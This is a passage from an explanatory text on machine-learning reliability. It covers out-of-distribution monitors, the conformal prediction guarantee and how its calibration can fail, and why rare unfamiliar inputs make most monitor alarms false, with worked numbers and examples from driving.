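|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 12.9% | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| Newsroom articles | 5.8% | 64.0% | 79.4% |
| Reddit posts | 0.0% | 2.4% | 48.3% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.2% | 47.4% |

The Mahalanobis monitor detected almost every chat message but missed most of the articles in both news collections. Such articles can cause failures. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Their method did much better on news, but on an English-to-French translation task it still missed 70 percent of unfamiliar inputs on average.

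### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. This guarantee does not depend on the network being accurate.

1. Developers collect 99 labelled calibration images that the network has not trained on.
2. For each image, they calculate how poorly the correct label fits, for example as one minus the probability the network gives it.
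3. They sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, the system outputs every label whose result is no higher than the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 95 at least 95 percent of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets are larger. The pedestrian detector might output both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the car could slow down in response.

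The argument depends on a representative calibration set. If the calibration images come from the team's usual routes, the guarantee does not apply to a child in rain at night. Even with a representative set, the 95 percent is an average over all conditions. If children in rain at night make up 1 percent of encounters, the output could omit "pedestrian" for every one of them and still meet the guarantee, provided it contained the correct label in about 96 percent of other encounters.

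The team could calibrate each condition separately, but a 95 percent guarantee then requires at least 19 examples of each condition. With fewer, the model must output every label to keep the guarantee. This would happen for the missing combination, because the team has no examples of it.

Developers can also use the ranking argument to set a monitor's threshold so that it raises false alarms on at most 5 percent of inputs like those in the calibration set. This does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses, because the calibration set contains none.

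### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if uncovered inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are uncovered, and that a monitor detects 95 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. For 10,000 inputs, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 95 | 5 |
| Covered | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, come from uncovered inputs. If one input in 10,000 is uncovered, the share falls to about 0.2 percent.

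A stricter limit on false alarms makes each alarm more likely to be real but lets more uncovered inputs through. With GRAM's miss rates for other foods, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 11 to 31 percent. The number of uncovered inputs missed would rise from 36 to 55 in every 100.

Even when an alarm correctly flags an uncovered input, the network may handle that input well, as the robot arm did with most new combinations. The network can also make mistakes on familiar inputs that raise no alarm. The number of errors a monitor prevents therefore depends on how often the network fails on flagged inputs and whether the fallback does better on them.

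How much harm false alarms do also depends on the fallback. A document classifier can send 590 pages in 10,000 to a clerk, but a car cannot brake hard that often in traffic. Uber tried to avoid this problem with its braking delay in Tempe.
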